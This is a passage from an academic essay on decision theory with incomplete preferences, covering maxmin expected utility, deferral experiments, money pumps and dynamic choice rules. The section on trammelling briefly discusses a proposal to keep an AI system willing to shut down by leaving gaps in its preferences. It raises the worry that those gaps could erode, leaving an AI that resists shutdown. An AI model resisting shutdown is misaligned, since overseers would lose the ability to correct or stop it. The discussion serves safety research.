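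- Consistency: if one option is objectively at least as good as another, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- Caution: if an option is not objectively at least as good as some constant option, the constant option is subjectively at least as good as it.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the two rankings satisfy all these conditions exactly when one utility function and one closed, convex set of probabilities represent both. The objective ranking then follows the unanimity rule, and the subjective ranking follows maxmin expected utility, which orders options by their lowest expected utility across the probabilities in the set.

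To see how the axioms lead to this rule, suppose A+ yields 8.5 in one state and 2.5 in the other, and the probability of the first state ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Its expected utility is then between 4.9 and 6.1.

1. A+ beats any certain amount below 4.9 at every probability in the range, so by consistency it is subjectively at least as good as that amount.
2. A+ is not objectively at least as good as any certain amount above 4.9, because its expected utility could be only 4.9. By caution, that amount is subjectively at least as good as A+.
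3. So A+ is subjectively worth exactly 4.9, its lowest expected utility.

By the same reasoning B is worth 4.4, and the agent ranks A+ above B, although unanimity left the two unranked.

The subjective ranking can't satisfy full independence, because mixing can remove uncertainty. Suppose an agent knows nothing about which of two states will occur, and is indifferent between a bet that pays one unit in the first state and a bet that pays one unit in the second. An equal mixture of the two bets gives half a unit in either state, while mixing the first bet with itself just gives the first bet. Gilboa and colleagues think the agent can reasonably prefer the certain half unit, but independence would require it to be indifferent between the two mixtures.

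Consistency is hard to reject, since a choice is difficult to defend if others can prove that the opposite preference is right. Caution is much more controversial. Gilboa and colleagues justify it by aversion to ambiguity, or unknown probabilities. A cautious decision maker would be embarrassed to say that she strictly prefers an uncertain option to a certain one without proof that the uncertain option is at least as good. They acknowledge that this condition is demanding and that many people find it unreasonable to judge options by their worst case. Caution therefore adds an attitude to the agent's values instead of following from its evidence or existing preferences.

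One of Troffaes's examples shows a drawback of maxmin expected utility. A coin has a probability of heads between 28 and 70 per cent, and an agent can take a certain 2.35 or one of several bets. Maxmin expected utility selects the certain 2.35, although at every probability one of two bets has an expected value of at least 2.4. The first pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and is the better of the two when the probability of heads is below 40 per cent. Above 40 per cent, the better bet pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The agent accepts less than the better bet's expected value because it doesn't know which of the two is better.

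Consistency still constrains an agent that rejects caution. Suppose its subjective ranking keeps the other conditions for maxmin expected utility, including that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. The agent then ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities contained in the original set. It might use the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 and rank A+ above B, or use only the range from 0.4 to 0.45 and rank B above A+, with lowest expected utilities of 5.3 for B and 4.9 for A+. If its subjective ranking also satisfies full independence, the set contains only one probability and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. Without caution, the agent still has to choose which probabilities to use, because its evidence doesn't determine them.

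*Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019) extends the theorem to agents that receive new information. Such an agent updates every probability in its set by Bayes' rule and then ranks the options by their lowest expected utility under the updated set. The subjective ranking may change and conflict with the agent's earlier plans. Faro and Lefort accept this because the agent completes its preferences only when it has to choose.

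The theorem applies to agents with unsettled probabilities, not to agents with unsettled values, because it requires the objective ranking to compare any two constant options. If A+, B and C are jobs whose pay and hours the agent knows in advance, all three are constant options, yet the agent can't rank them. Caution favours certain options over uncertain ones, so it can't be used to choose when every option is certain. Balance between the objectives is not a measure of caution either, because it depends on the units. C scores 4 on both objectives, but if the second objective is tripled, C scores (4, 12) and A+, at (8.5, 7.5), is more balanced.

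## Picking, deferring and forming a new preference

Each selection rule relies on a judgement beyond dominance, such as how the scales compare or how cautious to be. An agent facing A+ = (8.5, 2.5), B = (2, 8) and C = (4, 4) could instead act without ranking them. It could pick one for no particular reason, toss a coin, keep what it already has or wait. It could also try to form a new preference.

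### Picking

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition of choosing among options as taking one in an act "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". People pick when they are indifferent and so have no such differences to act on. The standard case is a shopper facing a shelf of identical soup tins, who would rather have any one of them than none but has no reason to take one instead of another.

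Leibniz thought picking was impossible, because choice always needs some reason. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, defends picking against several attempts to explain it away. One is that the tins differ in some tiny respect that the shopper would care about if she knew of it. But she could learn their weights to any number of decimal places and find that they match, or simply stop caring. Another, which Champagne finds in the work of Jon Elster, is that one tin catches her eye. Champagne objects that such a cause would turn picking into choosing. That objection seems too strong, because a tin's position may explain why her hand went left without making her want the left tin any more, so by the original definition she is still picking.

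Champagne also thinks it doesn't matter what the options are, provided the agent wants them equally, so a tin of soup and a banana would raise the same problem as two tins of soup. He is right about options that are tied, but A+ and B are incomparable. A small improvement to B would not settle the agent's choice, whereas taping a coin to one of the tins would settle the shopper's. In the original sense of the terms, then, an agent that takes A+ isn't choosing, because its preferences don't determine what it takes, and it isn't picking, because it isn't indifferent between the options.

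We could widen "picking" to cover taking any option without a reason to prefer it to the others. Ullmann-Margalit calls it unfair to treat picking as limited to small decisions. In her later paper *Difficult Choices* (2007), she argues that no choice is difficult in principle within rational choice theory, since someone who wants to maximise a value can at most find the calculation hard. But an agent with incomplete preferences can finish every calculation about A+ and B and still not know which to take.

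One objection to the wider sense is that it makes weighty decisions arbitrary. George (1992) discusses a version by R. George Wright, who argues that if basic values are incommensurable, there is ordinarily no conclusive moral reason to interrupt one's coffee to carry out a rescue. His conclusion would follow if any two options that served different values were incomparable. But an agent can have some gaps in its preferences and still rank a rescue far above a cup of coffee, just as Ashraf, in Sen's example, ranks the whole of Syria above Nineveh.

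Stone concludes in *The Concept of Picking* that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Where a gap remains, an agent can justify taking one of the admissible options, but not taking it over the others. That justification will satisfy a shopper but not the people who lose out from Ashraf's decision.

### Tossing a coin

An agent with no reason to favour either option could leave the decision to chance or select an option deliberately. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) compares the two methods. If the options are tied, the method doesn't matter. Gerasimou, citing Danan, explains in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) that an indifferent person doesn't care which option they get, or whether chance or somebody else decides.

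This is no longer true when the options are incomparable. The fair coin between A+ and B totals 5.25 at every weight. For an agent whose weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, the coin's total falls between those of A+ and B at both ends of the range, but B has the highest total at one end and A+ at the other. The agent therefore can't rank the coin against either option. The coin is a third incomparable option, and an agent that tosses it has already chosen one of the three.

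The agent may have a special reason to toss the coin. For example, if A+ favours one person and B another, a toss is fair because it gives them equal chances. But not every agent with these weights will care about fairness. The agent also has to abide by the result. If the coin lands heads, that doesn't strengthen the case for A+ over B unless the agent has resolved to treat the result as settling the matter.

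People sometimes want their choices made at random. Gerasimou cites experiments, including one by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in which people often changed their answers when they faced the same pair of lotteries repeatedly, and would pay a little to have the choice made randomly. Indecision could explain this behaviour, but so could indifference or a wish to hedge.

### Keeping the status quo

Bewley adds an inertia assumption to his theory of incomplete preferences. Under this assumption, an agent keeps its current position unless it prefers an alternative. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, adds that an agent that moves chooses an improvement to which it prefers nothing else on the menu.

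An agent that compares the four options by dominance moves to A+ if it starts with A, and keeps what it has if it starts with A+, B or C. An agent with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 would also leave C, for either A+ or B, but if it started with B, it would never exchange B for A+.

Under the inertia assumption, agents will often refuse to trade. Bewley's agent will buy the bet on the first state only for less than 0.4 units and, if it already holds the bet, will sell it only for more than 0.6.

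Incomplete preferences don't by themselves imply inertia, since an agent could exchange B for A+ without going against any of its preferences. An advantage of inertia is that the agent only ever moves to something it prefers. But its choice then depends on where it started. If two people have identical preferences and the same four options, but one starts with A and the other with B, the first will end up with A+ and the second with B, though neither person prefers one of these to the other. Whoever assigns the starting points therefore settles the tradeoff for them. Some decisions also have no obvious starting point. Ashraf, for example, can't keep things as they are, because he loses either the city or the thousand people.

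Psychologists have found that people give extra weight to whatever they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. Gerasimou distinguishes this from deferring a decision. Someone who holds one of two insurance policies and keeps it may be showing status quo bias. Someone with no insurance who can't decide between the two policies and buys neither is deferring, and being uninsured was not one of the options they were comparing.

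### Waiting until an option stands out

Gerasimou's 2012 model explains both deferral and the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982. Suppose people are choosing between two products, each better than the other in some respect. If a third product is added that is worse than the first in every respect but not worse than the second in every respect, more people choose the first.

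In the model, an option qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it;
- the agent prefers it to at least one other option on the menu.

The agent takes an option that qualifies. If none does, it waits. In a second version, where it has to choose, it may then take any option. Gerasimou has also studied a stricter rule, dominant choice, under which the agent acts only if some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu. The table compares these rules with maximality for an agent that ranks options by dominance. It adds an option B− = (1.5, 7.5), which is slightly worse than B on both objectives.

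| Menu | Maximality | Partial dominance, waiting allowed | Dominant choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ or B | wait | wait |
| A, A+, B | A+ or B | A+ | wait |
| A+, B, B− | A+ or B | B | wait |
| A, A+, B, B− | A+ or B | A+ or B | wait |

With only A+ and B available, neither is preferred to anything, so the agent waits. If A is added, the agent takes A+, because A+ is preferred to A. If B− is added instead, the agent takes B. The rule therefore produces both deferral and the attraction effect. It also explains Dhar and Simonson's (2003) finding that the effect is stronger when people are allowed not to choose. In the version without waiting, people may take either A+ or B, and adding A makes them all take A+. When waiting is allowed, nobody takes A+ until A is added, so the increase in people choosing A+ is larger.

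The rule is much less attractive as advice. It selects A+ from the original menu of A, A+, B and C only because the menu includes A, which is worse than A+ but has no bearing on how A+ compares with B. A seller could steer an agent who follows the rule by listing a slightly worse version of whichever product they wanted to sell. The rule also violates contraction consistency, because the agent may choose B when A, A+, B and B− are all available but not after B− is withdrawn. Gerasimou (2015), in *Partially Dominant Choice*, calls partial dominance an "intuitive tie breaker" and describes the model as more descriptive than normative.

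An agent who follows dominant choice cannot be steered in this way, and the choices it does make are fully consistent. But it may hardly ever act, because when objectives conflict, few large menus contain an option at least as good as all the rest. Some institutions can tolerate this. Gerasimou cites Hitt (2019), who argues that the US Supreme Court, which has been almost free to decline cases since 1988, protects the consistency of its opinions by avoiding complex disputes and leaving important questions unresolved.

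In these models, an agent that waits selects nothing. Gerasimou doesn't treat waiting as another option because the agent would then seem inconsistent, choosing A+ over waiting when the other option is A but waiting when the other option is B. Leaving waiting out of the options makes sense for a shopper who leaves without buying anything. But if waiting has consequences of its own, the agent should compare them with the other options. Sen's version of Buridan's ass starves by waiting when either haystack would have been better. Waiting is also of little use to an agent whose incompleteness is assertive, because the agent doesn't expect further thought to produce a ranking.

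### An experiment on indecision

It is hard to tell from a single choice whether someone is indecisive. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if preferences are complete. A person who has to take A+ or B will take one of them, whether they prefer it, are indifferent or can't decide.

Gerasimou's experiment addressed this problem by letting people select as many items as they liked from each menu, and by also letting half of them answer "I'm not choosing now". Between 2019 and 2021, 282 people at the University of St Andrews each saw 50 menus of two, three or four items. The items came from a set of six, each consisting of two £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants.

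At the end, one menu was drawn at random for each person, who received an item from it along with some cash:

- £2.40 if they now took one of the items they had selected earlier;
- £1.20 if they switched to an item they hadn't selected;
- £2.10 if they had put off choosing from that menu;
- £2.40 and a random item if they had selected everything.

Waiting therefore cost 30p if that menu was drawn, or 0.6p on average, and brought no new information about the items.

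Gerasimou left out nine people who always waited or always selected everything, and compared the others' choices with three models. One was utility maximisation with complete preferences, allowing ties. The others were maximality and dominant choice, both with incomplete preferences. For each menu, the distance between a person's selection and a model's prediction was 0 if they matched exactly and 1 if they did not overlap. Selecting one of two predicted items counted as a half. A model explained a person's choices well if the distances for all 50 menus added up to no more than 5. For simulated people who answered at random, the total was never below about 14.

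| Best model | Had to choose (138 people) | Could wait (135 people) | Everyone (273 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 61 | 30 | 91 (33%) |
| Maximality, incomplete preferences | 16 | 7 | 23 (8%) |
| Dominant choice, incomplete preferences | 0 | 37 | 37 (14%) |
| None of the three | 61 | 61 | 122 (45%) |

Incomplete preferences best explained the choices of 60 people, or 22 per cent, the same share as in the summary that Gerasimou (2026) published with the data. The share depended on whether the experiment let people defer, and was 33 per cent among those who could and 12 per cent among those who had to choose. Dominant choice predicts that people will sometimes select nothing, so it could hardly fit anyone who wasn't allowed to.

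The dominant choice model also separates indifference from indecision. If people are indifferent between two items, then whenever both are on the menu, they select both or neither. If they can't compare the two, they never select either one while the other is available. Of the 37 people whom this model explained best, 30 showed both patterns, for different pairs of items. Of the 23 people whom maximality explained best, 16 also appear to be indifferent about some pairs and indecisive about others, but their choices would look the same if they had been indecisive about every pair they didn't rank.

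About half of those who could wait did so at least once. They waited on 12 per cent of menus with two items, 7 per cent of those with three and 4 per cent of those with four. Partial dominance predicts a decline like this, because a larger menu is more likely to include an item that beats another. But the experiment didn't test that rule, and dominant choice could produce the same decline if a larger menu was more likely to include a person's favourite.

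The classification was not very stable. Gerasimou analysed the first and last 25 decisions separately. Of the 74 people who could wait and whose choices were well explained by a model, only 15 fitted the same model best in both halves and overall. Seventeen switched from one of the incomplete-preference models to utility maximisation, and eight switched the other way. Some may have learned what they liked during the experiment, which would make their incompleteness tentative. But 25 decisions are less informative than 50, so some of the switching may be noise.

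People who could wait also made more consistent choices. If we ignore the times they waited, 17 of the 135 chose in perfect agreement with some complete ranking, compared with 5 of the 138 who had to choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) had found a similar difference when people could select only one item at a time. This suggests that forcing people to answer can produce choices that don't reflect a stable preference. It doesn't show that waiting was wise, because avoiding a hard choice can never make someone's other choices less consistent.

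### Reasons and the will

Joseph Raz, in *Incommensurability and Agency* (1997), argues that reasons usually make several options eligible without requiring any one of them. A person then selects among them using the will, meaning the ability to choose and to act on the choice. On this view, someone who becomes a clarinettist instead of a lawyer acts for good reasons and needs no further reason for preferring music to law. Raz's account is close to Sen's defence of maximality, but Raz treats unranked options as normal in human choice.

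Ruth Chang thinks the will can do more. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argues that a person can create a reason by making a commitment. Her argument applies to options that are on a par, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. Some reasons hold independently of what a person wills, such as a job's pay and hours.
2. Sometimes these given reasons run out. They don't favour either job, but the jobs aren't equally good.
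3. The person can then commit to one job, putting their will behind what it offers.
4. The commitment is a new reason, and it can give the person more reason overall to take that job.

A person can create a reason this way only when the given reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody could use a commitment to justify taking A over A+. Chang also distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it. Someone who drifts into law takes the job but doesn't put their will behind it, and so gains no new reason to be a lawyer.

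We can model a commitment as a change in the weights, though Chang doesn't describe it this way. Suppose the agent with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 commits to the second objective and from then on uses only weights from 0.4 to 0.45. B beats A+ at every remaining weight, so the agent has formed a preference. Unlike an agent that merely picked B, it also has a basis for choosing from other menus.

The obvious objection is that if the agent had a reason to commit to the second objective over the first, the given reasons hadn't run out and the commitment wasn't needed. Without such a reason, the commitment was as arbitrary as picking, and so is the preference that rests on it.

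A defender of Chang can accept that nothing favoured this commitment over the alternative but deny that this makes the new reason worthless. A person may have a good reason to commit to some aim, because a life with settled aims goes better, without having a reason to commit to any particular one. Similarly, someone who promises to have dinner with one friend, when they could just as well have promised another, now has a real reason to turn up.

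The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the friend can hold the person to the promise, while someone who has made a commitment only to themselves can apparently release themselves whenever they like. Suppose an agent has committed itself to the second objective and then starts to find A+ tempting. If it may drop the commitment, it is hard to see how the commitment gives it a reason to resist. If it may not, Chang has to explain why it is bound by a decision that nothing supported over the alternative.

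A commitment can still give order to a person's later choices, which may be enough for someone choosing a career. It is less useful to an official who decides for others. If Ashraf committed himself to saving lives over saving cities, he could explain why he let Nineveh be destroyed, but its inhabitants could ask why he made that commitment rather than the opposite one.

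## Admissible choices made one after another

An agent can make several admissible choices in a row and still end up with a dominated option. Suppose it holds A+ = (8.5, 2.5), and someone offers to swap it for B = (2, 8). Neither dominates the other, so maximality permits the swap. Someone then offers A = (8, 2) for B, and maximality permits that too. The agent now holds A, which A+ dominates. If it decides on each offer by tossing a fair coin, it will end up with A a quarter of the time.

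### The money-pump argument for completeness

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational. The simplest argument against incomplete preferences goes like this:

1. The agent can rank neither A+ nor A against B.
2. It isn't irrational to take either of two incomparable options.
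3. The agent looks only at the present menu, and ignores both what it gave up earlier and what it may get later.
4. It can therefore swap A+ for B, and B for A, without making an irrational choice.
5. But it is irrational to end up with A after knowingly passing up the chance to keep A+ for free.
6. Since neither choice was irrational, the preferences must be.

The third premise is the easiest to reject. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects on the same ground to the standard money pump argument against cyclic preferences, because the agent in that argument behaves as if each choice were its last.

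The pump also isn't what Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls forcing, because rationality doesn't require the agent to go along with it at every step. The agent may stop at B, in which case the would-be exploiter has only exchanged B for A+.

The last step assumes that a series of choices can't be irrational unless one of the choices, or the agent's beliefs or preferences, is irrational. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample, which we can adapt to the agent with weights from 0.4 to 0.6. B beats A+ at 0.4, which supports the first swap, and A beats B at 0.6, which supports the second. But A+ beats A at both weights, so no weight supports making both swaps. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the whole series is no use to the agent unless it rules out some choice at the moment the agent makes it.

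### A pump for agents that look ahead

In Gustafsson's own argument, the agent can foresee every offer. The argument keeps decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open. So once the agent has swapped A+ for B, the fact that it could have kept A+ should not affect its later choices.

An agent with foresight can avoid the simple pump. While holding A+, it can see that the first swap leads to a choice between B and A, and that it might take either. A is worse than A+ and B is no better, so by its own preferences the agent could end up worse off by swapping and can't end up better off. Gustafsson concludes that the agent should refuse the swap. He thinks this holds even if the agent is sure it would stop at B, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later.

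This kind of caution doesn't always help. Suppose the agent must first choose between two menus, one with A and B and the other with A+ and B− = (1.5, 7.5). It might take A from the first menu, having passed up A+, or B− from the second, having passed up B. If it tosses a coin to choose from the menu, it ends up with a dominated option half the time, whichever menu it chose.

An exploiter can even use the agent's caution against it. Let A− = (7.5, 1.5). Suppose an agent holding A+ knows it will get the following offers, each only if it has refused all the earlier ones.

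| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = (8, 2) | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A− = (7.5, 1.5) | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B = (2, 8) | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B− = (1.5, 7.5) | keeps A+ = (8.5, 2.5) |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, A+ and B− are incomparable, so it might take either.
- At offer 3, refusing could leave it with B−, which is worse than B, or with A+, which is no better than B. It would accept B.
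- At offer 2, the choice is therefore between A− and B. They are incomparable, so it might take either.
- At offer 1, refusing could leave it with A−, which is worse than A, or with B, which is no better than A. It accepts A.

The agent gives up A+ for A at the first offer, although it could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers. This pump is forcing, and it works both on an agent that compares options by dominance and on one with weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could repeat the scheme to take a large sum from the agent, as long as the gaps in the agent's preferences remain after small changes in money.

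The argument assumes that a preference gap between two options remains when either option is made slightly worse. Gustafsson defends this by saying that whatever makes the two hard to compare should affect both in the same way. The assumption holds in the example, so an agent that wants to keep its incomplete preferences has to reject a different premise, and decision-tree separability is the natural choice.

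### Keeping to a plan and remembering what was refused

An agent that knows which offers are coming can treat them as a single decision. In the simple pump, its plans lead to A+, B or A, and maximality rejects the plan that leads to A. But if the agent plans to stop at B and then reconsiders when it gets there, it faces a choice between B and A, and could again take A. To avoid this, it has to keep to its plan, which philosophers call resolute choice, after Edward McClennen's work.

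An agent without a plan can also avoid ending up with a dominated option by remembering what it has turned down. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else pursue dominated strategies. He proposes that agents with incomplete preferences never settle on an option that is worse than one they turned down earlier. Under this policy, an agent that has swapped A+ for B must then refuse A, because A is worse than A+.

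The policy also blocks the four-offer pump. If the agent reaches offer 4, it has turned down B, so it can't take B− and would keep A+. Offer 3 is therefore a choice between B and A+. At offer 2 the agent can't take A−, because it has turned down A. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to either A+ or B. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so the agent has reason to refuse and no reason to accept.

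Gustafsson objects that A+ is no longer available when the agent refuses A, so it shouldn't affect the choice. That objection would be strong if the agent had to take something it liked less. An agent with cyclic preferences can escape a pump only by acting against one of its preferences at some point, but an agent with incomplete preferences never has to. It doesn't prefer A to B, so something other than its preferences has to decide between them. A memory of what it has refused is at least as good a tie-breaker as a coin, and it also keeps the agent from a dominated result. Gustafsson can still insist that the past gives the agent no reason to choose B, but the defender of the policy only needs the agent to be free to choose B and to have a reason for settling such cases by a rule.

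If the agent's preferences are transitive, it can forget any refused option that is worse than another refused option, because anything worse than the first is also worse than the second. The rule against choosing anything worse than a refused option needs an exception for bad luck. If the agent swaps A+ for B, loses B in a fire and can now have only A or nothing, it should take A.

When results accumulate, the agent has to compare totals. Suppose it chooses (0, 5) over (10, 0) on Monday and (25, 20) over (20, 30) on Tuesday. Neither chosen option is dominated, and Tuesday's is better than the one it refused on Monday. But its total is (25, 25), and the two options it refused would have given it (30, 30).

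Looking back at rejected options doesn't prevent missed gains either. An agent that holds A might be offered B and, if it accepts, then be offered A+ for B. If it keeps A, it hasn't turned down anything better than A, but it misses A+. Bewley's inertia assumption, under which an agent moves only to something it prefers, has the same drawback. It protects an agent that starts with A+ from ending up with A, but an agent that starts with A never reaches A+. To avoid both kinds of failure, an agent has to compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence whose result is worse than another's.

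The agent may not know whether A+ will be offered. Suppose the offer has probability q. Swapping A for B, and then taking A+ if possible, has expected scores of (2 + 6.5q, 8 − 5.5q). At q = 0.5 these are (5.25, 5.25), which neither beats A nor loses to it, so an agent that compares expected scores may keep A. Swapping beats A on both objectives only when q is above about 0.92. An agent that kept A at q = 0.5 might later learn that it had missed A+, but it also avoided a 50% chance of being left with B.

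### Strong maximality and its dynamic version

Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a rule that is stricter than maximality when preferences are intransitive. (He is not the Bradley who defended maximality against E-admissibility.) His example is a teacher who has only a range of marks for each of three pupils.

| Pupil | Maths | English |
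|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two pupils as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because he is behind in maths and level in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is ahead in one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. Maximality rules out only Bob. Strong maximality also rules out Carol, because she is ranked equal to Bob, who has already been ruled out. It repeats this step until no remaining option is ranked equal to an eliminated one.

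Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, but Richard Bradley thinks a rational person need not do so. He replaces transitivity with Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Preferences have a completion exactly when they meet this condition. The condition is also necessary and sufficient for strong maximality to leave at least one option to choose from every finite menu.

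When preferences are transitive, strong maximality and maximality permit the same options. Dominance is transitive, so the stricter rule changes nothing on the four-option menu and permits both swaps in the simple pump. It has to take account of time before it can help. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, adds this in a rule called dynamic strong maximality. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if

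- the plan is strongly maximal among those still open to it;
- no rival plan was better when the agent could still choose between them.

Once the agent has swapped A+ for B, stopping at B and going on to A both meet the first condition. Going on to A fails the second condition, because keeping A+ would have been better. In the pump with four offers, the rule permits only plans that end with A+ or B.

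Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain when its preferences allow but don't require it to. An invulnerable agent is both. Suzumura consistency and strong maximality make a short-sighted agent unexploitable when there is no uncertainty. The dynamic rule makes the agent opportunistic too, whether it makes a new plan at every step or predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them.

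The proofs also cover uncertain events, provided the agent's preferences stay stable. For an agent that makes a new plan at every step, the proofs also require that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. They don't require this for an agent that reasons backwards with the dynamic rule.

These results don't refute Gustafsson's argument on its own premises, because the dynamic rule takes into account plans that are no longer available and so violates decision-tree separability. Petersen shows that incomplete preferences needn't leave an agent worse off by its own standards if it gives up that principle.

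### Trammelling

An agent that follows the dynamic rule may seem to acquire preferences as it makes choices. After giving up A+ for B, it will always refuse A, as if it preferred B to A. The worry that such an agent will come to behave as if its preferences were complete is known as trammelling. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use gaps in an AI system's preferences to keep it willing to shut down, because the proposal depends on those gaps remaining.

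Petersen replies, in a section written with Eric Chen, that we should distinguish what an agent does from what it had to do. Suppose a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water sets off towards the hay. Anyone watching can now predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way when it set off. Similarly, an agent that can foresee the simple pump is free at the start to end up with A+ or B. It has lost only A, which is worse than A+.

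The reply is less effective when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the agent chose B over A+, believing this was the whole decision, and someone then unexpectedly offers it A. To avoid ending up worse off than it might have been, it must refuse A, although it never compared plans that led to A. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling and tries to limit it. If the unforeseen choices bring no new final results, no trammelling occurs. If they do, and preferences are transitive, the agent remains free to choose among incomparable options that no possible option beats.

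A further result gives the number of options that are certain to stay open in this way. It assumes that all possible options fall into separate classes, where options are comparable if they are in the same class and not comparable otherwise. With A, A+, B and B− there are two classes, and the agent always remains free to choose between A+ and B. But dominance doesn't generally produce such classes. If (9, 9) were possible, it would be comparable with both A+ and B, which are still not comparable with each other. The broader guarantee doesn't help either if every possible option could be slightly improved, because then every option is beaten by another. The limits on trammelling therefore depend on which options are possible, and they may give little protection to an agent that compares scores by dominance.

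### Contracts that fill the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell, to whom Petersen is replying, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would do better to complete them. For example, the board of two members, each of whom cares about one objective and can veto any trade, might hold A and know that it will be offered B, and then A+ in exchange for B. The first member would veto the move to B, so the board would stay at A. Both members would gain from a contract in which the first gives up that veto and the second agrees not to veto the move from B to A+.

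Sometimes a simple contract would favour one member, and the two have to draw lots. Suppose that in three cases out of four the board will hold A and be offered B, and in the fourth it will hold B and be offered A+. If both members gave up their vetoes, the board would end up with B three times out of four, and the first member's expected score would fall from 6.5 to about 3.6. Suppose instead that the first member gives up the veto with probability 1/3, while the second always does.

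| Final result | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A+ | 0 | 1/4 |

The chance of B is unchanged, and a quarter of the probability has moved from A to A+. Each member's expected score rises by 0.125. Wentworth and Lorell claim that some contract of this kind is available whenever one option beats another and a third is incomparable with both. If they are right, a board that keeps improving its arrangements will stop only when a single utility function can represent its choices.

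Thornley objects that the gain comes from replacing a bad decision rule. A board that vetoes every move it doesn't prefer is short-sighted. If it could look ahead, it would move from A to B to reach A+, even without ranking B above A. If it can't look ahead, it won't know that it missed A+, so it won't feel pressure to change. The contract argument then applies mainly to a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

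Even such a designer can't always help by filling the gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose that half the time an agent that takes B over A will later get an offer of A+, and half the time an agent that takes A over B will later get an offer of B+ = (2.5, 8.5). A short-sighted agent will miss an improvement half the time whether the designer makes it favour A, favour B or toss a coin.

The contract also requires that the members agree on how likely the offers are and can bargain easily. If the offer of A+ for B never comes, there is nothing to trade the first veto for. These conditions limit the argument but don't defeat it, because long-lived groups do face many offers and make deals.

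There is still dispute over whether an agent that keeps to a good plan has in effect completed its preferences. Its choices from a new menu would distinguish planning from having complete preferences. A board whose contract ranks A+ above B and B above A will always choose B over A. A planner is sure to do so only if A+ is or was available. Offered only A and B, with no later choices to follow, it may still choose A.

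### Peterson's pump and a vote among rankings

Peterson adds a third trade to the simple pump. After swapping A+ for B and B for A, the agent pays a small fee to exchange A for A+, which leaves it where it began, minus the fee. Peterson uses this to argue against Hare's prospectism, which allows an agent to choose whatever is best under some completion of its preferences. A different completion can justify each trade. Peterson calls this a weak money pump because prospectism only permits the trades, but he thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't permit a series of acts that the agent knows will lead to a loss.

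Kaivanto (2017), in *Ensemble prospectism*, proposes to let all the completions vote. Three strict rankings of A+, A and B place A+ above A:

- A+, B, A
- B, A+, A
- A+, A, B

A+ is above B in two of the three, and B is above A in two of the three. The vote therefore ranks A+ first, B second and A last, and an agent that follows it refuses both swaps. Kaivanto also argues that A+ is more likely than not to turn out to have higher utility than B. Nobody knows where B belongs, but it might be below A, and therefore below A+. If B is equally likely to be above or below A+ when it is above A, then overall it is more likely to be below A+ than above it.

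The vote stops the pump by completing the agent's ranking, and the completion depends on which options the agent counts. If the agent also counts B−, there are six possible rankings, and A+ and B tie with three votes each. If it adds an option slightly worse than B− and just as hard to compare with A+ and A, B wins by six votes to four. A seller could therefore make B win by listing inferior versions of it, as in the attraction effect. Kaivanto also treats the choice as an inference about preferences the agent has but doesn't yet know. This suits someone whose preferences are tentatively incomplete better than someone who denies there is any ranking to discover.

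### The price of avoiding dominated results

A complete ranking protects even a short-sighted agent from trading down to something worse, because the agent never accepts anything it ranks lower than what it has. The agent doesn't need to have compared every pair in advance. Gustafsson likens completeness to a calculator, which stores a method of adding numbers rather than every possible sum. But the method must still rank A+ against B, and neither the agent's existing preferences nor the threat of a money pump gives a reason to choose one completion over another. A short-sighted agent with a complete ranking can also miss improvements. If it ranks A above B, it will refuse to trade A for B and so never be offered A+.

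An agent can leave A+ and B unranked and still avoid dominated results by keeping to a plan or remembering what it has turned down. Either method requires it to carry information from one choice to the next, which separate AI sessions with no shared memory, for example, cannot do. Two agents with the same preferences may also respond differently to the same menu if one has given up A+ and the other never had it.

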